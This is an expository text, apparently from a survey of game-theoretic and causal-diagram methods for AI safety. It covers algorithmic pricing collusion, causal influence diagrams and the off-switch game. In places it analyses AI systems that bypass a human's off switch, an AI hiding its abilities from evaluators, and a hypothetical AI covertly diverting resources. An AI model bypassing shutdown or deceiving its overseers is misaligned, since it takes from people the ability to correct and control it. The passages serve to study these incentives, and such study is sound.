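Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sellers' prices. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge about 1.47, but their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92. We can use the formula to calculate the profits at these two prices, listing seller 1's first.

| | Seller 2 charges 1.92 | Seller 2 charges 1.47 |
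|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.92 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.47 | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. If the sellers meet repeatedly, each can keep the price high as long as the other does.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would learn to do this by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a seller keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of recent prices and the price it might charge next. After charging a price, the seller combines the old estimate with what it has just learned:

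new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round).

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest round gets, and δ is the discount factor. With α = 0.15, an old estimate of 20 and a latest result of 24 give a new estimate of 20.6. Most of the time the seller charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries a random one.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and in each one the sellers faced the same opponents until their behaviour settled. They couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. Prices usually ended up somewhat below the level that maximises joint profit, but well above the Nash level. The effect weakened as Calvano and colleagues added sellers, but remained substantial with three or four.

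High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Q-learning sellers with no memory of past moves restricted output even more than sellers who could remember and punish. In their own experiments, sellers responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices for a while, then gradually raising them back to the earlier level. Such punishments remove the incentive to undercut, so the high prices can be part of an equilibrium of the repeated game.

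But the sellers that colluded had learned together. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that companies would normally train an algorithm before using it in a market, where it would face rivals it had not trained with. They trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each seller could choose from 20 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round, so its table had 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 estimates. The chance of trying a random price fell from 100% at the start to 37% after 250,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Training ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed for 100,000 rounds, which happened in over 99% of runs.

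Eschenbaum and colleagues then tested the finished strategies against rivals from other training runs, or in markets with different costs and demand. They measured collusion with an index,

(average profit − Nash profit)/(highest joint profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 when the sellers maximise their joint profit. In the tests, collusion consistently broke down, and the sellers played the Nash equilibrium of a single round instead. Letting them continue to learn restored collusion, but only after many more rounds than would be practical in a real market.

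In terms of open games, each seller had learned a response to the continuation created by its training partner. A new rival creates a different continuation, so the same strategy may no longer be a good response. Sellers that could remember only their own previous price learned simpler strategies, which in some markets still led to collusion with new rivals. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should look for companies that coordinate the design of their algorithms, since independent training usually isn't enough for collusion.

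*Artificial Collusion* raises the related objection that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a company, and only when competitors are committed to using the same algorithm. Faster learners would weaken the first part, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that neural-network learners reached collusion sooner than Q-learning, though only in a subset of runs. The second part still matters, because faster learning doesn't mean that an algorithm will collude with a rival it didn't train with.

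Eschenbaum and Zahn connected the Open Game Engine to a Python library for reinforcement learning to build the software for their research. This shows that the engine can support serious experiments with learning algorithms. However, their paper describes the market as a standard Markov game, in which moves determine both payoffs and the next state. The paper's conclusions don't depend on the theory of open games.

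### One model behind many decisions

In its 2023 proposal, the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics argued that AI undermines the idea of separate players, because decisions that look independent may have a hidden connection. Companies may buy their pricing software from the same supplier, as airlines do, or rely on the same AI system, such as GPT-4. The institute expected language models to make markets less predictable than Q-learning had, but added that almost nothing was known about how these models make economic decisions.

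With the two prices in the table above, the result depends on what the model maximises and which prices it controls, so two companies don't become one player just by using the same model.

| Connection between the sellers | In an open game | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same model, which maximises the profit of whichever seller is using it | two separate players | 1.47 and 1.47 |
| A supplier chooses one price for both, to maximise each client's profit | one cloned decision | 1.92 and 1.92 |
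| One system sets both prices to maximise total profit | two decisions regrouped under one player | 1.92 and 1.92 |

A supplier could therefore raise prices just by choosing the rule that works best when all its clients follow it, even if no client wants to collude. This fits Eschenbaum and colleagues' warning about coordinated design.

The proposal also considers a system that has its own goal and makes decisions throughout a supply chain. It wouldn't need to persuade independent companies to cooperate, because it would already control their decisions. The institute thinks such a system could easily cause a deep recession, but that humanity as a whole would recover. The institute considers a slow, hidden diversion of resources much worse, and compares it with the secrecy of the first nuclear weapons programme. It acknowledges that these scenarios are hypothetical.

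The institute planned to study such risks by simulation. A modeller can change the algorithm behind each player in the engine, for example from an ordinary optimiser to Q-learning, and the institute expected a language model to be easy to connect. The proposal describes a research programme and contains no results on language models. The institute's 2025 account of learning with the engine is about airline tickets. Its other safety posts on the CyberCat Institute blog address different questions, such as how to build a neural network whose preferences stay the same whatever it learns.

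### One shared agent or several

Regrouping can also show how people might do better with one shared AI agent than with an agent each. If two neighbours in the investment game described earlier have an agent each, neither invests, and they get 0.6 each, or 1.2 in total. A single agent that maximises their total would have exactly one of them invest, giving them 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

In the pricing example, a single system was harmful because its payoff left out the buyers, who pay more when both sellers charge 1.92. Merging players helps the people whose payoffs the merged player takes into account, but it may harm everyone else. Even the people it helps may not benefit equally. In the investment game, the neighbour who invests gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. An agent that serves everyone may also know more than separate agents do, which could improve the result without any change in goals. A modeller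 could study the two effects separately by changing the wires that carry information in one version and the grouping of decisions in another.

Diffusion of responsibility is harder to express in this way. It occurs when members of a group each do less about a problem because they expect someone else to deal with it. In a team of AI agents, for example, every agent might skip a safety check for this reason, and all of them would be wrong about the others' strategies. If the check is worth the effort, at least one agent would gain by doing it, so the situation isn't an equilibrium. The engine could identify the check as a better move, but its output wouldn't show why no agent made it.

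Best responses can produce a similar pattern if checking lowers the checker's payoff and the agents choose independently. Suppose each agent gets 1 if anyone checks, and any agent that checks loses 0.25. An agent working alone always checks. With two agents, there is an equilibrium in which each checks with probability 0.75, and the chance that neither does is about 6%. With five agents, each checks with probability 0.29 in the corresponding equilibrium, and the chance that nobody checks rises to about 18%. Making one agent responsible for checking could solve the problem, because it is also an equilibrium for that agent to check and the others not to.

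This game, which economists call the volunteer's dilemma, fits some of the findings of Srinivasan and colleagues, but we chose its payoffs to produce that pattern. In the game, a group chat should help, since the agents could agree on who will check and none of them would gain by breaking the agreement. Chats didn't reliably help, which is evidence that something other than the incentive to leave checking to others was involved, such as how the agents understood their task. In an open game, the modeller assumes that understanding when choosing each player's selection function.

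## How causal influence diagrams find incentives

A modeller needs to know the payoffs to find the equilibria of an open game. But AI safety researchers often have questions about a system before anyone can put numbers on it, such as whether a program that recommends posts has an incentive to change its users' opinions. They can answer some of these questions without numbers by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict how an AI system will behave if it is trained to pursue an objective.

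### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world that no agent in the model chooses. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it maximises. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a direct effect. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the start of the arrow when it decides. The arrows can't form a loop. Researchers in this field usually call a strategy a policy.

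The recommender of Everitt and colleagues has one decision, which posts to show, and one utility node, the number of clicks. Its three chance nodes are the user's original opinion, a model of that opinion, and the user's opinion after seeing the posts. The arrows are as follows:

- The original opinion affects the model and the later opinion.
- The recommender sees the model before choosing posts.
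- The posts affect the later opinion and the clicks.
- The later opinion affects the clicks.

Everitt and colleagues give no numbers for this example, so we add some to see what the diagram leaves out. Suppose half of users start moderate and half polarised, and the model is right for 80% of them. Neutral posts leave opinions unchanged, while provocative posts polarise a moderate user with probability *q*. The table gives clicks per ten posts.

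| Opinion after seeing the posts | Neutral posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 2 |
| Polarised | 3 | 8 |

If *q* is 0.75, provocative posts bring an average of 6.5 clicks from a user who started out moderate, and neutral posts bring 5. Polarised users also click more on provocative posts, so the recommender shows provocative posts to everyone. If *q* is 0.25, provocative posts bring an average of only 3.5 clicks from a user who started out moderate, so the recommender shows neutral posts to the users its model classes as moderate and provocative posts to the rest.

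### Four incentives

Everitt and colleagues define four incentive concepts and give a test for each that uses only the diagram. In the table, a "useful" observation is one that could help the agent choose.

| Concept | Question | Test | Recommender variables that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent gain by knowing this variable before deciding? | Add an information link from the variable. Is it a useful observation? | original opinion, model |
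| Response incentive | Does every optimal strategy respond to changes in this variable? | Remove the links from useless observations. Does a path of arrows lead from the variable to the decision? | original opinion, model |
| Value of control | Would the agent gain by choosing how this variable is set? | Remove the same links. Does a path lead from the variable to a utility node? | all four |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's influence on this variable matter for its utility? | Does a path lead from the decision through the variable to a utility node? | later opinion, clicks |

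To decide whether an observation is useful, we follow arrows in either direction to trace every path from it to the utility nodes that the decision can affect. We treat the decision and the agent's other observations as known. A known variable blocks a path if it passes an effect along or is a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. If both neighbours point to a variable, that variable blocks the path unless the agent knows it or something it affects. An observation is useless if every path is blocked, a condition called d-separation.

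In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from the original opinion through the later opinion to the clicks. Nothing blocks this path, because the recommender doesn't observe the later opinion before choosing posts, so observing the original opinion could increase clicks. When *q* is 0.25, observing it would raise the average from 5.85 clicks to 6.5.

A second example from Everitt and colleagues shows how value of information and response incentives differ. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school applicants attend, which affects their education and therefore their grades. Gender doesn't affect grades in this example and isn't useful for predicting them, so we remove the link from gender to the prediction. Race has no value of information, because the program already receives the high school as an input, which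 blocks the path from race to grades. But the path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race.

If the university hides the high school from the program, the response incentive disappears. Race now has value of information, so the program would use it if it gained access to it. A prediction is counterfactually fair if changing someone's race, along with everything that race affects, would not change the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal strategy violates this condition exactly when race has a response incentive. Some response incentives are desirable, such as an AI system's incentive to respond to its off switch.

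Value of control covers variables that the agent can't influence. The recommender would gain from users who were polarised to begin with, but its posts can't change what people thought before they saw them. The instrumental control incentive leaves out such variables. To define it, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent's decision affects one variable as if it had chosen *d*, while everything else happens as usual. If X is the variable, U the utility and *o* what the agent has observed, the incentive exists when, for some *d* and under every optimal strategy,

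E[U with X as it would be after *d*, given *o*] ≠ E[U, given *o*].

E stands for the expected value. Suppose *q* is 0.75 and the model classes a user as moderate. The recommender shows provocative posts, and the expected number of clicks is 6.8. If the user saw the same posts but had the opinion that neutral posts would have left them with, the expected number would be only 3.2. The other 3.6 expected clicks come from changing the user's opinion.

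To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, calculated from the posts and the model of the user's original opinion. The later opinion then has no arrow to the utility node. In our example, the recommender would show neutral posts to everyone classed as moderate, even when *q* is 0.75. Actual clicks would fall from 7.25 to 6.15. Some posts would still polarise people as a side effect, because the test covers only effects that the system gains from.

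### What the tests prove

A test is sound if a diagram that fails it can't have the incentive, whatever the numbers are. It is complete if, for every diagram that passes, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision, so no sound test based only on such a diagram could rule out more cases.

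A negative result is therefore much stronger than a positive one. The recommender's diagram passes the test for a response incentive on the original opinion, and the incentive exists when *q* is 0.25. When *q* is 0.75, the diagram is the same, but the recommender shows everyone provocative posts and has no response incentive.

The tests also can't measure the size or direction of an incentive. If *q* is 0.01 and the model classes a user as moderate, the recommender shows neutral posts. If that user's opinion were polarised as provocative posts would polarise it, but the posts shown stayed neutral, clicks would fall by less than 0.02. This counts as an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion just as the 3.6 clicks did, although here the system gains by leaving the opinion alone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of incentives.

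Despite the restriction to one decision, a modeller can still analyse a long task by treating the choice of a whole strategy as a single decision, or by fixing the strategies for later decisions in advance. But neither approach works when several agents choose strategies in response to one another.

### Several agents

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had already extended influence diagrams to games in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003). In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. The paper introduces these diagrams with an example about two neighbours, Alice and Bob. Alice wants a sea view from her patio and considers poisoning a tree in Bob's garden. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it, and can call a tree doctor.

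Alice needs to know what Bob would do about a sick tree to tell whether poisoning it is worthwhile. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's strategy, because once he has seen the tree's condition, its cause makes no difference to whether the tree will survive. Koller and Milch say that Alice's decision strategically relies on Bob's, but Bob's doesn't strategically rely on hers. We can therefore solve Bob's decision first and use the answer to solve Alice's.

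The test for this, called s-reachability, adds an imaginary node that represents Bob's strategy, with an arrow into Bob's decision. The test takes as given Alice's decision and everything she knows when she makes it. If an unblocked path then connects the imaginary node to a utility of Alice's that her decision can affect, her decision may rely on Bob's. This test is also sound and complete, and it works for diagrams with any number of decisions.

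An agent may need to know another agent's strategy even after seeing that agent's move. In a card game that Koller and Milch describe, the first player sees a card and bets or passes, and the second player sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first player's strategy to work out what the bet reveals about the card.

A relevance graph has an arrow wherever one decision relies on another. If the graph has no loops, the decisions can be solved one at a time. Decisions in a loop, such as those in matching pennies, have to be solved together. Koller and Milch report that splitting games up this way can greatly reduce the computation needed to find equilibria.

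The diagrams can also be much smaller than game trees. In another example, landowners along a new road decide one after another what to build. Each has private information about their own plot and sees only what the nearest neighbours to the north have built. The diagram grows linearly with the number of landowners, while the tree grows exponentially. The tree can be smaller when different moves lead to very different situations, because a simple diagram includes every variable in every case.

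### More subgames than in a tree

In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), Hammond, Fox and colleagues added subgames and subgame perfect equilibrium to these diagrams, and published software for computing the equilibria. A subgame here is a part of the diagram whose decisions can be solved without knowing the strategies outside it.

A diagram can have more subgames than the corresponding tree. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worker who is hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to hire. Suppose the firm cares about the worker's education but not about how hard they work. The tree has no smaller subgames because the firm can't tell the branches for hard-working and lazy workers apart. The diagram has no arrow from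 the worker's character to the firm's utility, so the hiring decision can be solved separately for each level of education. Subgame perfection in the diagram can therefore exclude empty threats that it would miss in the tree.

Hammond and colleagues also define trembling hand perfect equilibrium, in which strategies must remain optimal when other players occasionally make mistakes. In their example, robot 1 fulfils orders in a warehouse and may break things if it moves quickly. Robot 2 sees how fast robot 1 moves and can patrol to repair the damage, but may then get in the way. The table gives the payoffs calculated from their numbers, with robot 1's first.

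| | Robot 2 patrols | Robot 2 doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot 1 moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In a subgame perfect equilibrium, robot 2 patrols only if robot 1 moves quickly. Robot 1 then gets 2 at either speed, so both speeds are possible. But if robot 2 sometimes makes a mistake, moving quickly earns slightly more than 2 and moving slowly slightly less, so only moving quickly is trembling hand perfect.

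### Interventions that agents know about

Hammond and colleagues call a multi-agent diagram a causal game if every arrow in it represents a causal effect. Analysts can use causal games to predict what happens when someone outside the game changes part of it. The prediction depends on whether the agents learn of the change before they choose their strategies.

In the original version of the hiring example, half of all workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. There are three kinds of equilibrium. The worker's expected payoff is 5 when nobody goes to university, 3.5 when everybody goes, and 4 when half of the hard-working people and none of the lazy ones go.

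If we observe that a worker went to university, we can rule out the first kind of equilibrium, so the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 or 4. If someone forces the worker to go and the firm doesn't know, we can't rule it out. In that kind of equilibrium, the firm may plan to reject graduates because it never expects to see one, so the worker's expected payoff could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm knows in advance that everyone has to go, it hires all graduates, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

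To represent the difference, Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism node for every variable in the diagram. A decision's mechanism node contains the agent's strategy, and a chance variable's contains its probabilities. Arrows between mechanism nodes show what each agent takes into account when choosing a strategy. If the worker is forced in secret, only the decision changes. If the firm knows, the worker's strategy changes, and an arrow from that strategy to the firm's lets the firm adapt.

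### Finding the agents

So far the modeller has decided which nodes are decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose finding decision nodes by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

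A simple example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left, so it goes right. It goes left instead if it learns that the experimenters now usually put the cheese on the left, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

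The procedure changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records which mechanisms respond. The mouse's strategy responds to changes in both the ice and the location of the cheese. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenters then make finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The strategy no longer responds to changes in the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The procedure labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility.

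Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy is usually not an agent after training, but the training process is. Anyone looking for goals in such a system therefore has to examine how its developers trained it.

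Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under strong assumptions. For example, the experimenters must be able to set every mechanism freely, and all agents must play a subgame perfect equilibrium after every change. If two agents have the same utility, such as a robot and a human who want the same outcome, the procedure labels them as one agent. Its experiments therefore don't determine how to group such agents, a choice that Capucci and colleagues leave to the modeller.

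The experiments can also expose mistakes in diagrams. Kenton and colleagues question the redesigned recommender, which earned its reward from predicted clicks. Developers would normally train the click predictor on data from past users, whose opinions had already changed in response to posts. The predictions, and therefore the recommender's strategy, would still depend on how posts change opinions. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must not include such effects, but their diagram looks the same whether it does or not, because it doesn't show dependences between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than a strategy depends on another mechanism.

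A second example is a learning system with two parts. A critic predicts the reward of each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows no incentive to control the reward, because the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Yet the system as a whole tries to increase the reward. A diagram with two agents is correct, but the tests for single-decision diagrams don't apply to it. A simpler diagram that treats both parts as one agent shows the incentive.

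### Agents who disagree about the game

Causal games assume that all agents know the same diagram and the same probabilities, much as Bayesian open games assume a common prior. This assumption fits AI evaluations poorly, because an AI system may be wrong about what its evaluators are testing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) lets each agent have its own diagram of the game, beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, beliefs about their beliefs, and so on.

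In one example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly. The system has high ability with probability 0.1, and the human can already see its ability level. The human gets a payoff of 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. But it wrongly believes that the human can't see its ability and that the human is looking for dangerous capabilities, so it always reports low ability.

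The human deploys the system only if its report is true. A system with high ability therefore hides it and isn't deployed. Averaged over both levels of ability, the system gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it expected 1 and could have got 1 by being honest. This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system believes it is playing.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria still exist when the model includes all these beliefs. However, they consider such equilibria unrealistic, because these conflict with the idea that all agents know each other to be rational. They propose cutting off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth, calculating best responses at the deepest level and then working upwards. The result depends on where the chain ends, but the method predicts what agents who misunderstand one another will do.

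Economists have studied similar mistakes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews a model by Schumacher and Thysen of a worker who makes cold calls and ignores their effect on reputation. The worker overestimates the benefit of the calls, so an employer can pay the worker less to make them.

### Where the diagrams come from

The choice of variables affects the results of all these methods. If a modeller leaves out the variable an agent ultimately cares about, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will label a cause of that variable as the utility instead. Everitt and colleagues' tests also require the modeller to know the causal relationships. These are easier to know for AI systems than for most subjects, because developers choose the objective and much of the design. But a diagram's arrows are fixed, and Everitt and colleagues note that causal relationships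 that change over time are hard to represent.

Recent work has automated parts of the construction. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal graph, though the graph must already be known. The procedure adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows into the node from that variable and its direct effects. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws a diagram of its own task, acts on it and revises it as new information arrives. The arrows can therefore change between steps, but their accuracy depends on how well the model identifies cause and effect, and the proofs apply only if the arrows are correct.

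Other papers extend what the diagrams can describe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on causal games to develop decision models that can be composed.

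## An off-switch decision modelled in three ways

An AI system can't finish its task once someone has turned it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a system would still let a human decide whether to turn it off. Their game is small enough to write out in full as a game tree, a causal game and an open game.

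### The game

An AI can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who either lets it act or switches it off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the AI knows only how likely each value of U is. The AI's goal is to benefit the human, so both receive U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

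Let U be 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1. Acting then yields 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 on average, and switching off yields 0. A perfect human allows the action only when U is 4, so deferring yields 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

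Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*. Deferring yields

0.9 × 4 × (1 − *p*) − 0.1 × 6 × *p* = 3.6 − 4.2*p*,

which is more than 3 only if *p* is below 1/7. We can explain this threshold by asking what the AI should conclude when the human stops it. If *p* is 0.2, the human stops a good action with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a bad one with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. After a stop, U is therefore still 4 with probability 0.69, and the action is worth 0.92 on average. The AI would want to act despite the human's answer, so it has no reason to ask. Below 1/7, a stop is strong enough evidence to make the action look harmful.

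The AI gains from deferring only because the human's answer depends on U. A perfect human allows the action 90% of the time. If a human instead allowed it at random 90% of the time, deferring would yield only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike. In their model of human error, mistakes are less likely when more is at stake. As an example of when an AI should not defer, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

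*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this result requires an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building such an AI is a difficult open problem. If the AI instead received a payoff of 1 whenever the action happened, it would get 1 from acting and 0.9 from deferring to a perfect human, so it would bypass the human.

### The game tree

The tree begins with a chance move that determines U. The AI then chooses among its three moves, and the human chooses only if the AI defers. The tree has eight ends, four for each value of U. An information set joins the AI's two decision points, because the AI can't tell them apart.

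Backward induction starts with the human, who allows the action when U is 4 and stops it when U is −6. We replace these two decisions with their values, 4 and 0, and average over the AI's information set. This gives 3.6 for deferring, 3 for acting and 0 for switching off, so the AI defers. If the human errs with probability *p*, we replace those decisions with chance moves, whose values are 4(1 − *p*) and −6*p*.

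Nash equilibrium alone would give a less clear answer. A perfect human has four strategies, and we can work out the AI's payoffs against each.

| Human's strategy | AI acts | AI switches off | AI defers | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow if good, stop if bad | 3 | 0 | 3.6 | AI defers |
| always allow | 3 | 0 | 3 | AI acts |
| always stop | 3 | 0 | 0 | AI acts |
| stop if good, allow if bad | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | AI acts |

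If the AI acts, the human never has to answer, so every strategy gives the human the same payoff. Only the equilibrium in which the AI defers is subgame perfect. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also uses a game tree to solve a version in which the human is rational only with some probability.

### The causal game

The causal game has a chance node for U, decision nodes for the AI and the human, and a payoff that both receive. The other three nodes all have arrows into the payoff. Arrows also run from U and the AI's decision to the human's decision, because the human knows U and whether the AI has asked.

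To apply the single-decision tests, we hold the human's strategy fixed and treat the human's answer as a chance node. The graph then permits value of information on U. It also permits an instrumental control incentive on the human's answer, because a path runs from the AI's move through the answer to the payoff. It rules out a response incentive on U because the AI observes nothing before choosing.

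Whether the permitted incentives exist depends on the numbers. If the human never errs, the AI gains nothing by learning U, because deferring already yields 3.6. If *p* is 0.2, learning U would raise the AI's payoff from 3 to 3.6. The instrumental control incentive is absent in both cases, because the AI's move doesn't change how the human would answer. But if the AI could include an explanation that reduced the human's error rate from 20% to 5%, deferring with the explanation would yield 3.39, and part of that payoff would come from the AI's influence on the answer.

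That influence would be helpful, but the test would give the same result if the AI influenced the human by deception. *Human Control* (2023) therefore adds conditions to causal influence diagrams. It defines shutdown instructability, which requires an AI to follow the human's instructions without inappropriately influencing the human, and proves that an AI with this property preserves human control and avoids harming the user.

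When both players choose, the graph also shows the order in which to solve the game. The AI's decision relies on the human's strategy, but the human doesn't need to know the AI's strategy because they see its move. We can therefore solve the human's decision first, as in the tree. If we removed the arrow from the AI's move to the human's decision, the graph would no longer permit an instrumental control incentive on the answer, but each decision would rely on the other.

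The effect of an intervention again depends on whether the AI knows about it. Suppose someone distracts a perfect human, so that *p* rises from 0 to 0.2. If the AI doesn't know, it still defers, and the payoff falls to 2.76. If the AI knows before choosing its strategy, it acts and the payoff is 3, but the human no longer has a say.

Observing a stop also differs from causing one. If we see a perfect human stop the AI, we learn that U is −6, but if an outsider presses the switch, we learn nothing about U, which still averages 3. Hammond and colleagues also define counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if a human who stopped the AI had let it act. To answer this one, we update our beliefs about U based on the stop, change the human's decision and recompute the payoff. With *p* at 0.2, the result is 0.92, as calculated earlier.

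### The open game

We constructed the following open game ourselves as an illustration, using the treatment of chance from Bolt and colleagues. It has four parts:

- a chance move that draws U and sends one copy to the human and another to the payoff function
- the AI's decision, with three moves and no observation
- the human's decision, which observes U and has two possible answers
- a payoff function that takes U and both choices, and returns the payoff to each player.

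The boxes for the AI and the human can be side by side, because the human's answer matters only if the AI defers. From the AI's point of view, everything else is a context made up of the distribution of U, a value the AI can't observe, and a continuation that gives each move's expected payoff for each value of U.

| | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human with *p* = 0.2 |
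|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| U = −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.76 |

To model the erring human, we replace the human's box with a random function that has the same inputs and outputs. This changes only the continuation's values for deferring. The AI's box, including its selection function, and the distribution of U stay the same.

We can also replace the human with two reviewers who each err independently with probability 0.1. With one such reviewer, deferring yields 3.18. If both must approve the action, deferring yields 0.9 × 4 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.01 = 2.91, and the AI acts without asking. If approval from either is enough, deferring yields 3.45. Requiring a second approval removes the AI's reason to ask because most actions are good, and the extra veto mainly adds a chance of blocking one by mistake.

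The AI's choice depends only on these few values, however complicated the reviewers are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by ordinary methods, proving that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

If the perfect human remains a player, the open game has the same four Nash equilibria as the tree. In three of them the AI acts, so the human's answer doesn't affect the payoff, and Bolt and colleagues' decision rule doesn't remove these equilibria. Ghani and colleagues' conditioning operator could require the human to have a good answer even when the AI never asks, but they developed it for games without chance. Here we can do the backward induction by hand, by fixing the human's best strategy before composing the game.

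The modeller can also change the AI's selection function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) guarantees deference in a related game by giving the AI several separate utility functions. In our open game, a simple version would be an AI that first makes sure the human can still stop it and only then considers its payoff. This AI would defer to the human who errs 20% of the time, although its payoff would be 0.24 lower as a result.

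### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

So far the human has known everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. The AI doesn't know the version, but it knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it yields 0.

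| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, the human's best strategy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, the human's strategy stays the same, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4. So in the best joint plan, the AI sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

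Each model has to change. The tree now starts with four chance branches and has 16 ends. The human can't tell legacy from modern code, so information sets join the human's decision points too. Backward induction can't begin, because the human's best answer depends on in which cases the AI asks. On version 1.0, the human should say no if the AI asks only about modern code, but yes if it asks only about legacy code.

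In the causal game, chance nodes for the version and the code replace U. Information links run from the version to the human and from the code to the AI. The graph now shows, without any numbers, that each decision relies on the other. The AI's strategy and the code both affect the AI's move, which the human sees, so the path from the strategy through the move and the code to the payoff is open.

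In the open game, chance sends the version to the human and the code to the AI, and the other wires stay where they are. The human's continuation now depends on the AI's strategy in a way that changes the best answer, as the example with version 1.0 shows, so we can't choose the human's strategy first and treat it as a fixed function.

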